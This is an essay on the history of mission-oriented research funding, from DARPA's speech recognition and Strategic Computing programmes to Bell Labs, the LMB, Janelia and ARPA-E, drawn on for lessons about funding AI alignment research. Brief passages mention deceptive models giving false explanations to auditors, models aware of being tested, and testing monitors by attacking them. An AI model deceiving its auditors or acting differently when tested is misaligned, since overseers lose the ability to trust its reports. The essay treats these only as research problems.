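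Most of the teams tried to give the computer knowledge of grammar and what the speaker was likely to mean. James and Janet Baker, doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, relied on probabilities instead. They worked out which words usually follow each other and combined this with how well each word matched the sound. Their method, which uses hidden Markov models, was far from mainstream AI at their university, but it soon outperformed its rivals. HARPY grew out of their program.

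The Bakers continued their work at IBM, where a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary took about an hour to decode a sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997, 26 years after the government's programme began and 21 years after it ended, the company released dictation software that could follow continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

The warning some observers draw from this history, against short-term goals in an immature field, seems only partly right. The common target gave people a reason to compare very different approaches, and an unfashionable one did best. The agency's clearer mistakes were to leave the tests unsettled and to stop when the results were promising but not impressive to watch.

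DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984 and this time agreed the tests with the researchers beforehand. It held annual evaluations that attracted even groups without a contract, such as the University of Cambridge. Everyone quickly adopted whatever worked best, and the methods soon reached commercial products. According to the National Research Council, this may also have narrowed the range of approaches. Alignment researchers who all adopt the same proxy task would run a similar risk, and they would find it harder to tell whether the winning method was the right one, because they can't check the result as easily as anyone can check whether a dictation program has written down the right word.

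### The Lighthill report

In Britain the demand for results came from the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science. Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says the council was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. The two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent opinion. He described it as a lay person's view, formed after two months of reading and discussion.

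Lighthill divided AI research into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, such as computer control of factories, and of using computers to study the brain. He dismissed the work meant to connect the two, most of which aimed at building intelligent robots, and doubted that AI was a valid field.

The report may have been less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill some initial direction. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. He therefore already favoured useful research when he began the report, and another mathematician might have written a very different one.

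At a public debate, the American AI researcher John McCarthy objected that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. Other researchers carried on and made considerable progress.

Historians disagree about how much damage the Lighthill report did. In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025) writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly as a result. But the Edinburgh department was already in trouble. The psychologist Richard Gregory had left in 1970, and the remaining researchers quarrelled over administrative duties and access to computers. One of its leaders, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, supported Lighthill because he too valued AI mainly as a way to understand the mind. He called this work "cognitive science", a name still in use, and moved to Sussex in 1974.

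Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by allowing the university to reorganise it and sideline its founder, Donald Michie, though he had an obvious interest in believing this. That year, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research and recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, so his recommendation is fairly strong evidence that Edinburgh needed more support than it had been getting.

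The report's influence in the United States is also disputed. The sociologist James Fleck thought it helped shift DARPA's money from robotics towards research with a definite mission. The Stanford Research Institute suffered from this shift, although its robot Shakey had led to lasting advances in planning and machine vision. But the AI researcher Saul Amarel said the report "didn't affect this country". American officials already wanted more practical results, so the report may have been useful to them without changing their minds.

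### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA promised AI researchers far more money in exchange for military applications. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for critical problems in defence. The agency planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. In a later book, also titled *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) give most of the credit for the idea to Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office in 1983, and describe the programme as a source of patronage for his professional community.

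Kahn wanted to develop the underlying technology and thought it foolish to promise particular uses. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was more willing to name some, and the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* argues that this is largely why he persuaded Washington to support the programme. Each of the three main services got a demonstrator: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, a computer assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

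The promise brought in a lot of money, as these federal figures from the National Research Council show.

| Federal funding for AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44m | $86m |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | $13m | $73m |
| Strategic Computing, all counted as applied | $49m | $115m |
| Total | $106m | $274m |

Applied research rose from 58 to 69 percent of total funding, so researchers who complained about the new emphasis were right that funding had shifted. But funding for basic research still nearly doubled. The exact shares aren't very reliable, because politics affects how officials label such budgets.

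About 60 percent of Strategic Computing's money went to industry, much of it to established defence contractors. The contractors struggled to meet the milestones for the demonstrators because the AI didn't work well enough or was hard to fit into larger systems. A small industry had grown up around expensive computers designed for the AI language LISP, but it collapsed when companies such as Sun Microsystems began to sell cheaper general-purpose machines. DARPA had helped to fund both kinds of machine, since Sun's designs drew on another of its programmes. By the end of the decade, officials were more interested in fast computers for problems such as weather modelling.

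The programme did support useful work, including the return to speech recognition. A former director of the agency reportedly said that everything it had spent on AI was justified by one program, which planned the movement of troops and equipment in the Gulf War of 1990–91. A former director is likely to judge the agency's spending generously, but the system was clearly useful.

In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. The self-driving vehicle seems to have been premature, since driverless cars now carry passengers in several cities. DARPA had picked a sensible problem, but no contractor could have solved it on schedule in the 1980s. A funder who sets both the problem and the deadline can choose a good problem and still waste money because the deadline is too early.

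### Rothschild's customers and contractors

In 1971 Lord Rothschild, a biologist who had run research at Shell and now headed the British government's policy staff, proposed a general rule for publicly funded applied research. A government department would be the customer and say what it wanted, and researchers would be the contractors and provide it if they could. The Spectator (1971) found the idea interesting but wanted the government to try it in some areas and keep it well away from others.

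The government adopted a slightly weaker version. The research councils had previously received money for applied work without conditions. Some of that money would now go to government departments, which would commission the research themselves (The Spectator, 1973). The councils resisted furiously because they feared for their independence.

It wasn't clear what problem this would solve in medicine. In 1971 an MP asked how often in the past five years the Medical Research Council had refused a project the health department requested. Margaret Thatcher, then the minister responsible for science, answered that it had never done so (Hansard, 1971). If the department was already getting all the research it asked for, it had little to gain from controlling the money unless it had better questions to ask.

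Biomedical research was the only field in which the government fully reversed the change. *Rothschild reversed* (Davies, 2018) shows that this went against national science policy. Less than a year earlier, an official review had recommended keeping the system with no special treatment for medicine, but the health departments returned all the transferred money to the council on 1 April 1981. They may have found they had little to add to the council's judgement, or the council may have been better than its counterparts at getting its way. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against the principle in fields where the customer knows more. UK AISI, for example, was an unusually knowledgeable customer when it ran the Alignment Project.

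### Why Hindsight and TRACES disagreed

Two American studies in the 1960s tried to measure how much useful technology depends on research done without a practical goal. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight traced 20 weapons systems back to about 700 earlier advances. It classified 91 percent of these as technology and 9 percent as science, including only about 0.3 percent as undirected science. The National Science Foundation then commissioned TRACES, a 1968 study of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. About 70 percent of the 341 advances it identified came from research without a practical goal.

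The difference is mainly due to how far back each study went. Hindsight mostly stopped at 1945, about 20 years before the systems it studied, whereas TRACES went back about 50 years. In TRACES, undirected research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90 percent of it was complete a decade before. Hindsight therefore left out the years when such research would have been most visible.

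A study that doesn't look back far enough can miss the origin of a product. Dragon released its dictation program in 1997, so a study that looked back 20 years would begin in 1977 and miss the whole Speech Understanding Research programme, including the Bakers' time at Carnegie Mellon. The Bakers' work had a practical aim, so the example doesn't support undirected research in particular.

The two studies also counted differently. Hindsight compared each weapon with the one it replaced and counted only what was new, so it left out any physics that both relied on. Each sponsor got findings that suited it, since the Defense Department could use them to defend mission-oriented work and the National Science Foundation could use them to defend basic research.

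Both studies traced successful technologies back to earlier research, so neither could measure how much undirected research led nowhere. A funder needs to know what the grants it is considering will probably produce. The NIH patent study by Li and colleagues is more helpful because it started with grants and followed their results. Even if TRACES was right about undirected research, results that take 25 years will not persuade a funder who expects superintelligence within three years.

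### Explainable AI

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, is the closest of these cases to interpretability research. It aimed for AI programs to "clearly explain the basis of their actions", as Defense Media Network put it. For example, an analyst might want to know why a system had picked out one video from thousands, or a soldier might have to decide whether to trust an autonomous vehicle. The research teams had to build systems that could explain their decisions and then test the explanations on people.

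This requirement made computer scientists run experiments with users, which many of them would probably not have done otherwise. The programme's managers concluded that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help.

These findings are useful for understanding people but less useful for alignment, because someone can find an explanation helpful even if it misdescribes what the network did. This might never harm an analyst sorting videos, but it could badly mislead an auditor looking for deception, since a deceptive model's most convincing explanation may also be false.

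The programme also paid for more basic work. It helped fund a study of networks that generate pictures by David Bau, who defended curiosity in the recent dispute over interpretability, and his colleagues. They found individual units that helped to draw trees, and when they switched these off, the trees disappeared. This is much closer to the Golden Gate Bridge experiment than to a tool for analysts. Olah's team was doing similar research at OpenAI without the programme, so interpretability would have developed anyway. But DARPA's demand for usable explanations left room for research into how networks work, much as Licklider's demand for better command systems had left room for AI.

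### From safety to security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It wanted the institute to concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Alignment research still grew after the change, because the institute opened the Alignment Project five months later.

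The new name probably did little harm to this work, because a model that deceives its operators is also a security problem. The departures to Resolution in 2026 will probably affect the institute's future alignment research more than the name change.

The American institute changed more noticeably than its British counterpart. In late 2024 the two jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on national security and on helping American companies compete. That September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering both security and how often the models repeated the Chinese government's views. It also continued to look for security flaws in American products. Most of its work had always been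 testing and standards, so the new priorities had more effect on which risks and models it examined than on alignment research.

### The Alan Turing Institute

Ministers put more direct pressure on the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to its chair saying that defence and national security should become its main focus. He also called for new leadership and suggested that the institute's long-term funding, including a five-year, £100 million grant, might depend on the changes.

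The institute agreed to do more for defence and security. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September. Staff complained to the charity regulator about how the institute was run, and said that projects on subjects such as online safety and health inequality were closing.

Kyle's letter can't have caused all of this. The institute had already begun to cut projects and warn staff of redundancies in 2024, after criticism that it was trying to do too much. Many staff had also told its board that they lacked confidence in its leaders. It had a defence and security programme long before the letter. Kyle probably made the institute drop other subjects faster and more completely than it would have chosen to. Its legal status as an independent charity gave it little protection because the government supplied so much of its core funding.

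## What mission-oriented research institutes elsewhere show

Like the Alan Turing Institute, some of the most admired laboratories of the past century relied heavily on one funder. The telephone company AT&T paid for Bell Labs, Britain's Medical Research Council paid for the Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute pays for the Janelia Research Campus near Washington. A single funder evidently doesn't rule out good research, so a lot must depend on what the funder wants and how long it will wait for results.

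The table compares these three with two American government bodies that mostly paid outsiders to do the research. ARPA-E funds energy technology, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) organised civilian science during the Second World War.

| | Who chose the problems | Length of funding | Size of groups | How work stopped | Who used the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs | Managers and researchers, with the telephone network in mind | Open-ended while AT&T had its monopoly | Small research groups in a very large laboratory | Managers moved people to other work | AT&T, then the electronics industry |
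| LMB | Mostly its scientists | Core funding, with reviews every five years | Small teams that share equipment | A review could end a project | Other teams in the laboratory, then biologists and drug companies |
| Janelia | Leaders choose the areas, scientists the projects | Five-year terms for new group leaders | Two staff per new group leader | Individual reviews, or closure of a whole area | Thousands of biology laboratories |
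| ARPA-E | Programme managers | A few years per project | Outside teams | A programme manager could end a project early | Energy companies, if they want them |
| OSRD | Scientists and officials, with the armed forces | Until the war ended | From a few people to thousands | Officials ended or transferred contracts | The armed forces |

### Bell Labs and its telephone company

AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925. The company had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, and regulators let it recover much of the cost of research through customers' bills. It also expected to run the same network for decades, so it could wait a long time for a better component.

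The telephone network gave researchers practical problems to solve. Exchanges used mechanical switches that wore out, and long-distance lines used vacuum tubes that burned out and consumed a lot of power. Mervin Kelly, who directed research, wanted an electronic replacement and hired physicists to study materials that might provide one. He chose the problem but didn't set a method or a deadline. In December 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, two members of William Shockley's group, made the first working transistor. A manager who needed something usable soon might well have told them to improve the vacuum tube instead.

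AT&T could also misjudge what people wanted. It spent years developing the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, and began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970. Hardly anyone bought it. With competitors, AT&T might have dropped the Picturephone sooner, but it might also have dropped its work on semiconductors.

The government broke up AT&T in 1984, and Bell Labs gradually had to do more work that would help sell products. AI companies are in some ways more like AT&T after 1984 than before it. They have urgent problems of their own and plenty of money, but they also have competitors, so they could lose their lead through a delay that would have done the old AT&T little harm.

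### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

The LMB was tiny by comparison. According to Janelia's *Models of Inspiration*, during its best period, from 1950 to 1980, it never had more than 250 scientists and support staff or 30,000 square feet of laboratory space. That is about 11 square metres per person. Its scientists won Nobel Prizes on eight occasions for discoveries from those years. One of these discoveries was a way to make unlimited copies of a single antibody, which drug companies now use to treat cancer and arthritis.

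Luka Gebel, Chander Velu and Antonio Vidal-Puig read the laboratory's archive, including its board minutes, interviewed managers and outside collaborators, and published their account in *Nature* in 2024. King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024) summarises what they think explains the laboratory's success. Small teams shared equipment, which encouraged collaboration across disciplines, and managers could quickly redeploy a small team when a project ended. The LMB promoted its own people, although many managers would worry that this breeds conformity. It gave tenure without strict publication targets.

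The three researchers also credit the laboratory with a "fail fast" approach, in which it reviews projects every five years and may end them. Some projects need much longer than that to succeed. Max Perutz, the LMB's first chairman, began studying the structure of haemoglobin in 1937 and solved it in 1959. Reviewers who demanded a finished result every five years would have ended his project long before then. But he had progress to show them in 1953, when he found that attaching heavy atoms to the protein would let him work out its shape. This made the problem look solvable.

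The LMB's way of judging success may be its most useful idea for alignment. Besides papers, the LMB considers whether other teams in the institute adopt the tools a team develops. A colleague who needs a tool for her own experiment will soon find out whether it works. An alignment institute could similarly record which of a team's methods other teams use, without having to predict which results will matter in ten years. This measure can mislead, though. Interpretability researchers adopted sparse autoencoders very widely before Google DeepMind's team decided that the field was putting too much work into them.

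Gebel and his colleagues conclude that funders are wrong to move money from basic biology to research closer to treatment. Their study is weak evidence for this, because it covers one laboratory with an extraordinary record. It does show that a laboratory can review its projects regularly without requiring them to be useful soon.

### Janelia's design

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute opened Janelia in 2006 partly to find out whether it could reproduce places like Bell Labs and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* reports that Janelia's first director, Gerald Rubin, thought both labs had internal funding, excellent shared equipment, limited tenure and small groups whose leaders still did experiments, and that both rewarded cooperation.

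Janelia's planners settled these rules first and chose the research areas only after construction had begun. They picked brain circuits and better microscopes because they thought other funders were neglecting both. Janelia is therefore only partly a mission-oriented institute, meaning one that exists to solve a stated problem rather than to advance a discipline. According to Physics Today's *New Hughes center a biological reflection of the old Bell Labs*, Rubin wanted ideas with about a 20 percent chance of success and planned to tell anyone whose idea had a 90 percent chance to go away and think of something bolder.

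*Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, by Rubin and Howard Hughes president Erin O'Shea, describes Janelia's terms for group leaders in 2019. A new group leader gets five years and funding for two staff. Rubin and O'Shea consider this equivalent to a group of five at a university, because she has no grants to write or classes to teach and can use the shared facilities. If she passes a review, she gets five more years and a larger group. She then competes for Howard Hughes funding to take to another institution. If she doesn't win it, she receives about $1.5 million for a two-year transition.

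At Janelia, small groups were good at inventing tools but bad at making them in quantity, so the institute created project teams. These operate much like start-ups, with specialists who turn a promising tool into one that anyone can use. The separation makes sense because a biologist who needs a sensor usually doesn't want to spend years perfecting it for strangers. By 2019 Janelia had sent more than 5,600 samples of its fluorescent dyes to over 900 laboratories. Similar teams could maintain shared tests and interpretability software for alignment research, since a researcher who needs new papers has little reason to do that work.

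It is harder to say whether Janelia was worth the money. The alternative in 2001 was for Howard Hughes to support 360 university scientists instead of 300. Rubin and O'Shea are confident that Janelia passes what they call the deletion test, meaning that its work wouldn't have happened elsewhere in the same period if Janelia hadn't existed. They run the institute and its parent, so their confidence isn't independent evidence. They also admit that even in another decade it will be difficult to compare Janelia's tools with what 60 more university scientists would have discovered.

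### How it drifted, and what the cure cost

Rubin and O'Shea are franker about what went wrong at Janelia. They found "a slow, steady drift toward a more conventional environment" unless managers resisted it. People increasingly protected successful programmes, documented their own achievements and took fewer risks together. Nearly everyone at Janelia would eventually need a job elsewhere, and other employers look at who is first author on a paper.

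Their solution was to give each research area about 15 years and then replace it. If an area succeeded, other funders would take it over, and if it failed, Janelia should give up on it. They chose a fixed term because they doubted that anyone could recognise the right moment to stop. They also separated decisions about topics from decisions about people, since a good scientist could leave with her funding when her area closed.

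Janelia began one 15-year programme in 2019, on how the brain produces thought, and another in 2022, on how cells work together in organs. In June 2026, less than halfway through either, it announced that it would close both. McMurray (2026), in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*, reports that the institute will concentrate on *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult, so that researchers can watch its entire brain at work. Rubin said that the scientists in the two programmes were first-rate, but that their work no longer met the requirement that it be impossible to do elsewhere.

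Six to eight Janelia laboratories that study rodents have about three years to finish their work and move, and each gets an extra $1 million. One scientist said, "I cannot trust HHMI anymore." Another, a group leader, complained that four or five years was enough to set up experiments but not to turn them into papers that another employer could judge. Janelia had also barred group leaders from seeking outside money.

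An institute that exists to do work others can't should stop that work once others can do it. NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* describes the sort of gamble that Janelia's founders wanted. Janelia expects the number of scientists working on the fish to grow from about 10 to 100 or more, and O'Shea would be delighted to understand a single complex behaviour, such as schooling, within ten years. But researchers accept long, risky projects partly because they believe the funder will wait. By breaking that promise, Janelia may have made its next group of scientists more cautious, which is the problem it was trying to solve. It would have done better to promise researchers support for a fixed period without committing to any topic.

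An alignment institute could learn from this before it has to close a research area. Resolution's research directors, for example, would have less reason to defend a failing area if they knew their staff would keep their salaries for two years after it closed.

### Programme managers who can stop a project

DARPA and its imitators have no permanent research staff to protect. Typically, a scientist or engineer joins the agency as a programme manager for three to five years. She picks a technical goal, persuades the agency's leaders to pay for it, chooses teams at universities and companies, and sets their milestones. She follows the work closely and moves money from stalled teams to those making progress. Because she will soon leave, she has little time to waste and no long-term career at the agency to worry about. But her programme may lose its best advocate when she goes.

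The Obama administration launched ARPA-E within the Department of Energy. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal records to examine how its staff manage projects after awarding the money. Most public funders hardly intervene at that stage, but ARPA-E's staff can abandon, shrink or expand a project, and change its deadline or budget. This flexibility gives a funder a reason to take more risks at the start, since it doesn't have to pay for the whole project before finding out that the idea is bad.

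Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, also compared the projects ARPA-E's programme managers chose with those the agency would have funded by following its expert reviewers' scores. The managers tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, and another 5, 5 and 1. A funder who averages the scores will choose the first, by 4 to about 3.7. A programme manager can read the negative review, decide that it is mistaken and choose the second. The finding is good evidence that individual discretion changes which projects are funded, but it doesn't show that those projects turn out better.

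*Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 and compared them with rejected applicants, firms funded by other government programmes and other clean-energy start-ups, 1,262 in all. The ARPA-E firms patented at about twice the rate of similar firms, according to UMass Amherst, and start-ups with other government funding had no such advantage.

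The ARPA-E firms did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than other clean-energy start-ups. The study measured commercial success by whether firms survived, raised venture capital, were acquired or went public. One possible explanation is that ARPA-E is good at telling strong applicants from weak ones but can do little when there isn't yet demand for a new technology, such as a new kind of battery. With only 25 funded firms, the study could also have missed a moderate commercial benefit. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports ARPA-E's objection that the study left out start-ups that grew from university research the agency had funded. That is a fair objection to using the study to judge the agency's total effect, but not to the comparison between start-ups.

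DARPA has an advantage because the armed forces can buy what its contractors invent. One person interviewed for *Things I learned talking to the new breed of scientific institution*, an essay on recent institutes, thought the model depended on having such a rich customer. Another thought that giving project leaders so much autonomy works for focused goals but wastes a lot of money on more speculative ones.

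In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney set out three conditions under which the model fits. The funder needs a mission. The technology should be at an early stage, when a good idea can still bring a large improvement. And something should be keeping ideas from reaching users, such as investors who won't pay for early work or experts who don't know about each other. Goldstein said in a University of Cambridge announcement that there was no evidence that the model would work well for funding science in general.

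Alignment research meets the second and third conditions fairly easily, because its methods are young and few people will pay for protection against systems that don't exist yet. It is more doubtful whether its mission is specific enough. A programme manager has to turn the widely shared goal of safe AI into a technical target, then use that target to decide which teams to stop. This is harder than at ARPA-E, where managers know what a battery is supposed to do.

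### Wartime research

People who think superintelligence is close sometimes want a crash programme like those of the Second World War. President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in 1941 under the engineer Vannevar Bush. It signed more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies, including one for a radar laboratory at MIT that grew to almost 4,000 people. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, economists who have studied OSRD's records, say it put speed ahead of cost and often backed several approaches to a problem at once. They also describe its close contact with the armed forces, which could explain what they needed and test new equipment in the field.

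Its famous successes built on discoveries others had already made. The radar laboratory started from a British device that produced powerful microwaves, which a delegation had brought to America in 1940. Alexander Fleming had noticed penicillin in 1928, and a team at Oxford had shown that it cured infections in mice before the American effort began. The remaining work was hard, but researchers already knew that radar could detect an aircraft and that penicillin could kill bacteria.

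A crash programme did much worse where the underlying science was missing. Hundreds of British and American chemists tried during the war to make penicillin without the mould. They failed, and doctors relied on penicillin from mould that companies grew in large tanks. A chemist at MIT found a workable synthesis only in 1957. The wartime chemists had an urgent goal, plenty of money and a way to check at once whether they had succeeded, but they didn't understand the chemistry well enough.

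Gross and Sampat found that the places where OSRD spent most on research became centres of innovation in the same technologies, and that the effect lasted until at least the 1970s. A large alignment programme might likewise train people and build up groups that outlast it, even if it missed its original goal.

Work such as monitoring AI agents or securing the computers they run on is probably the closest match in alignment to wartime radar. Engineers know roughly what a good monitor should do, and they can test it by attacking it. A general theory of why a trained model will stay honest is more like the synthesis of penicillin. Hiring more people might help, but nobody can promise a theory by a given date.

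### Focused research organisations and new institutes

Convergent Research, an American nonprofit founded in 2022, tries to bring some of the focus of a crash programme to peacetime research. It sets up focused research organisations, each with one ambitious project, a leader and money for five to seven years. The leader hires a team and largely runs it as she likes. When the money ends, the organisation disbands or turns into something larger. Convergent looks for projects that are too big for a university laboratory and need closer coordination than a group of laboratories can manage, but won't make enough money to attract investors.

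One of these organisations develops Lean, a computer language for writing mathematical proofs that a machine can check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve olympiad problems in 2024, and mathematicians around the world use it too. But Lean dates from 2013, ten years before the organisation existed, so the new structure can account for only some of the later improvements. Lean also suits this kind of organisation unusually well, because thousands of users can tell the developers what is broken and a proof either passes the check or doesn't.

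*Things I learned talking to the new breed of scientific institution* covers Convergent and four other institutes that began between 2021 and 2023, mostly with money from a few billionaires. The Arc Institute, which trained the genetic model Evo 2, gives biologists money to study whatever they like. Arcadia Science publishes its research only on its own website and hopes to profit from it. Speculative Technologies applies DARPA's methods to materials and manufacturing, and FutureHouse is trying to automate biology with AI. Most were too young to judge when the essay appeared.

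Early announcements from these institutes are also poor evidence of how well their structure works. Several started with projects that were already mostly complete, so that they could publish something impressive within months and attract staff. The essay describes this as sensible marketing, and it probably is, but a new institute's first results may reflect its founders' previous jobs more than its structure.

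Interviewees said that some institutes had at first hired brilliant scientists who disagreed with how the place worked, and regretted it, because those scientists spent money on other aims and made their colleagues doubt the plan. Rubin and O'Shea came to the same conclusion at Janelia. Several interviewees also knew of organisations that had hired a hundred people within months and lost their common purpose. Resolution is growing more slowly than that, and its separate research areas may keep people with different views out of each other's way. But an alignment institute that hires only people who share its outlook will find it harder to notice when that outlook is wrong.

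Donors have since begun to commit much larger sums. The Astera Institute plans to spend over $600 million in ten years on a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for working out how the brain recognises faces. Like Janelia's fish research, the programme aims to explain how a brain produces behaviour. Its average annual budget is still smaller than Janelia's, which Janelia has given as $130 million. At that rate, Resolution's entire $160 million grant would cover about fifteen months of Janelia's operations.

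### The institutes nobody studies

Most of what people believe about research institutes comes from the ones that succeeded. Suppose 80 of 100 institutes have small groups and 20 have large ones, and one in ten of each kind becomes famous. Eight of the ten famous institutes will have small groups. Someone who visits only those ten could easily conclude that small groups made them successful, even though group size made no difference.

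Janelia's founders risked making this mistake when they looked for features that Bell Labs and the LMB shared. Other institutes they admired had quite different rules. At Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology institute near New York, groups range from two to 20 people and about 80 percent of the money comes from outside. The Carnegie Institution's embryology department gets half its money from outside and lets each group leader have up to eight researchers. At the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, established groups average about ten people, and nearly all group leaders have to leave after nine years. So good biology doesn't require internal funding or very small groups. None of the three offers ordinary tenure, but Janelia's planners chose them as like-minded examples, so that similarity may reflect what they were looking for.

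Timing also matters. The LMB opened just as physicists' X-ray methods were becoming good enough to reveal the structure of large molecules, and the same people under the same rules might have discovered much less in 1910.

Historians rarely write about research institutes that fail. Google founded Calico in 2013 to study ageing, and it had ample money, patience and freedom from outside grants. *Things I learned talking to the new breed of scientific institution* reports that several people at newer institutes regard it as an example to avoid. Calico said little about its work for years, explaining that its research would take a decade or more. The essay's author thinks it has achieved relatively little since, and suspects that timid choices of topic did more harm than secrecy. The evidence for this is weak, because it consists of the author's admittedly limited knowledge of Calico and the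 opinion of another ageing researcher. The judgement also depends on hindsight, since people would now be recommending secrecy and ten years without scrutiny if Calico had found a drug that extended life.

The ARPA-E start-up study is more trustworthy than most of these histories because it includes firms the agency turned down. Alignment funders could collect similar evidence by tracking rejected applicants. They would need to start now, while they still have the applications and can ask the applicants for permission to follow their work.

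### Conditions that alignment shares and lacks

Alignment research has an obvious user, because AI companies need to control the models they sell. Their own researchers are in roughly the position of Bell Labs. An outside institute is in a worse position because it can hand over a method but can't make anyone use it. ARPA-E's start-ups show that good inventions may struggle when the inventor has no committed buyer. An independent institute might avoid some of this by getting a company's engineers to say early on what evidence they would need before changing how they train a model.

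Some of the work can be tested quickly. Anthropic's researchers could turn off a model's apparent awareness of being tested, rerun the tests and compare the results, which is as fast as anything at Janelia. But wartime engineers could also test their radar against the actual enemy. German engineers adapted by trying to jam it, and Allied researchers learned from each encounter and could try again. Alignment researchers may not get a second attempt with a system capable enough to do lasting damage.

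Alignment research most lacks a goal that is both precise and widely agreed on. Kelly could ask for a switch with no moving parts, and everyone at Bell Labs would have recognised one. The LMB's scientists had no single goal, but they agreed on what would count as the structure of a protein. Alignment researchers can sometimes agree on similarly narrow questions, such as whether a proof is valid or a monitor caught an attack. An institute should probably review its work against goals this narrow, because people who disagree about the larger problem can still agree on whether they were met.

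The LMB's history also offers a warning about interpretability, the part of the field most like biology. In the 1960s Sydney Brenner chose to study a tiny worm because its nervous system was small enough to map completely. In 1986 his colleagues published the wiring of all 302 neurons. The map has been very useful to other biologists, but four decades later nobody can use it to predict everything the worm will do. The LMB could let the mapping take more than a decade because it was also funding many other projects, most of which didn't depend on the map.

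## Who sets the research agenda and how funders are kept at a distance

The Medical Research Council let scientists at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology choose most of their own problems, but like every funder, it still decided whether to keep paying for the work. In alignment research, a few donors make most of the funding decisions, and much of the money researchers hope to receive next is held as shares in the companies whose models they study.

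### Influence without orders

Suppose two equally able researchers apply for one grant. One thinks companies can make advanced AI safe by testing it better, and the other thinks they should stop building it. A funder who agrees with the first will probably find her proposal stronger, and won't need to tell her what to do afterwards. After a hundred such choices, outsiders may see a hundred researchers who sincerely agree with each other and not realise that one funder picked them all.

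Researchers also worry about renewal, sometimes with good reason. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation announced that it would leave a handful of subjects. These made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, but a group working on one of them could lose its main funder, whatever the grantmaking staff thought of its work. One participant in the discussion defended the couple, saying that Moskovitz gave more than anyone else they knew of to the causes they cared about most. That is a good reason to be grateful to him, but it also means that a group he drops has few other funders to turn to.

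Donors who lack the time to assess research rely on a small pool of advisers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. Suppose each of five funders has a 20 percent chance of liking an unusual proposal. If they judge it independently, the chance that at least one likes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If four of them follow the same adviser, there are only two independent judgements, and the chance falls to 36 percent.

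Applicants' guesses about what funders want also shape the research agenda. The OpenAI Foundation describes its AI resilience programme as "supporting practical technical solutions". A theorist who reads this may decide not to apply, even if the foundation would have liked her idea. The foundation wouldn't learn this from its rejected proposals, because she never submitted one. Funders could learn more from an anonymous survey asking researchers what they would study if they didn't need a grant.

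In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival had merged into one community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They examined online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, which pay for new work and show newcomers what kind of work wins.

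Their account is plausible, and it resembles the complaint from inside the field that newcomers all take the same courses. But it can't easily separate the effects of money from those of shared beliefs, since people who fear superintelligence would probably read the same forums even if nobody paid them. Alignment researchers could reply that every small discipline trains its own recruits and judges its own work, as Polanyi thought scientists should, but that reply is weaker when one donor pays for much of the training, research and judging.

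### Dependence on one donor

Coefficient Giving, which supplies roughly half of the field's philanthropic money, accepts that this concentration is a problem. According to Transformer, it conceded in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

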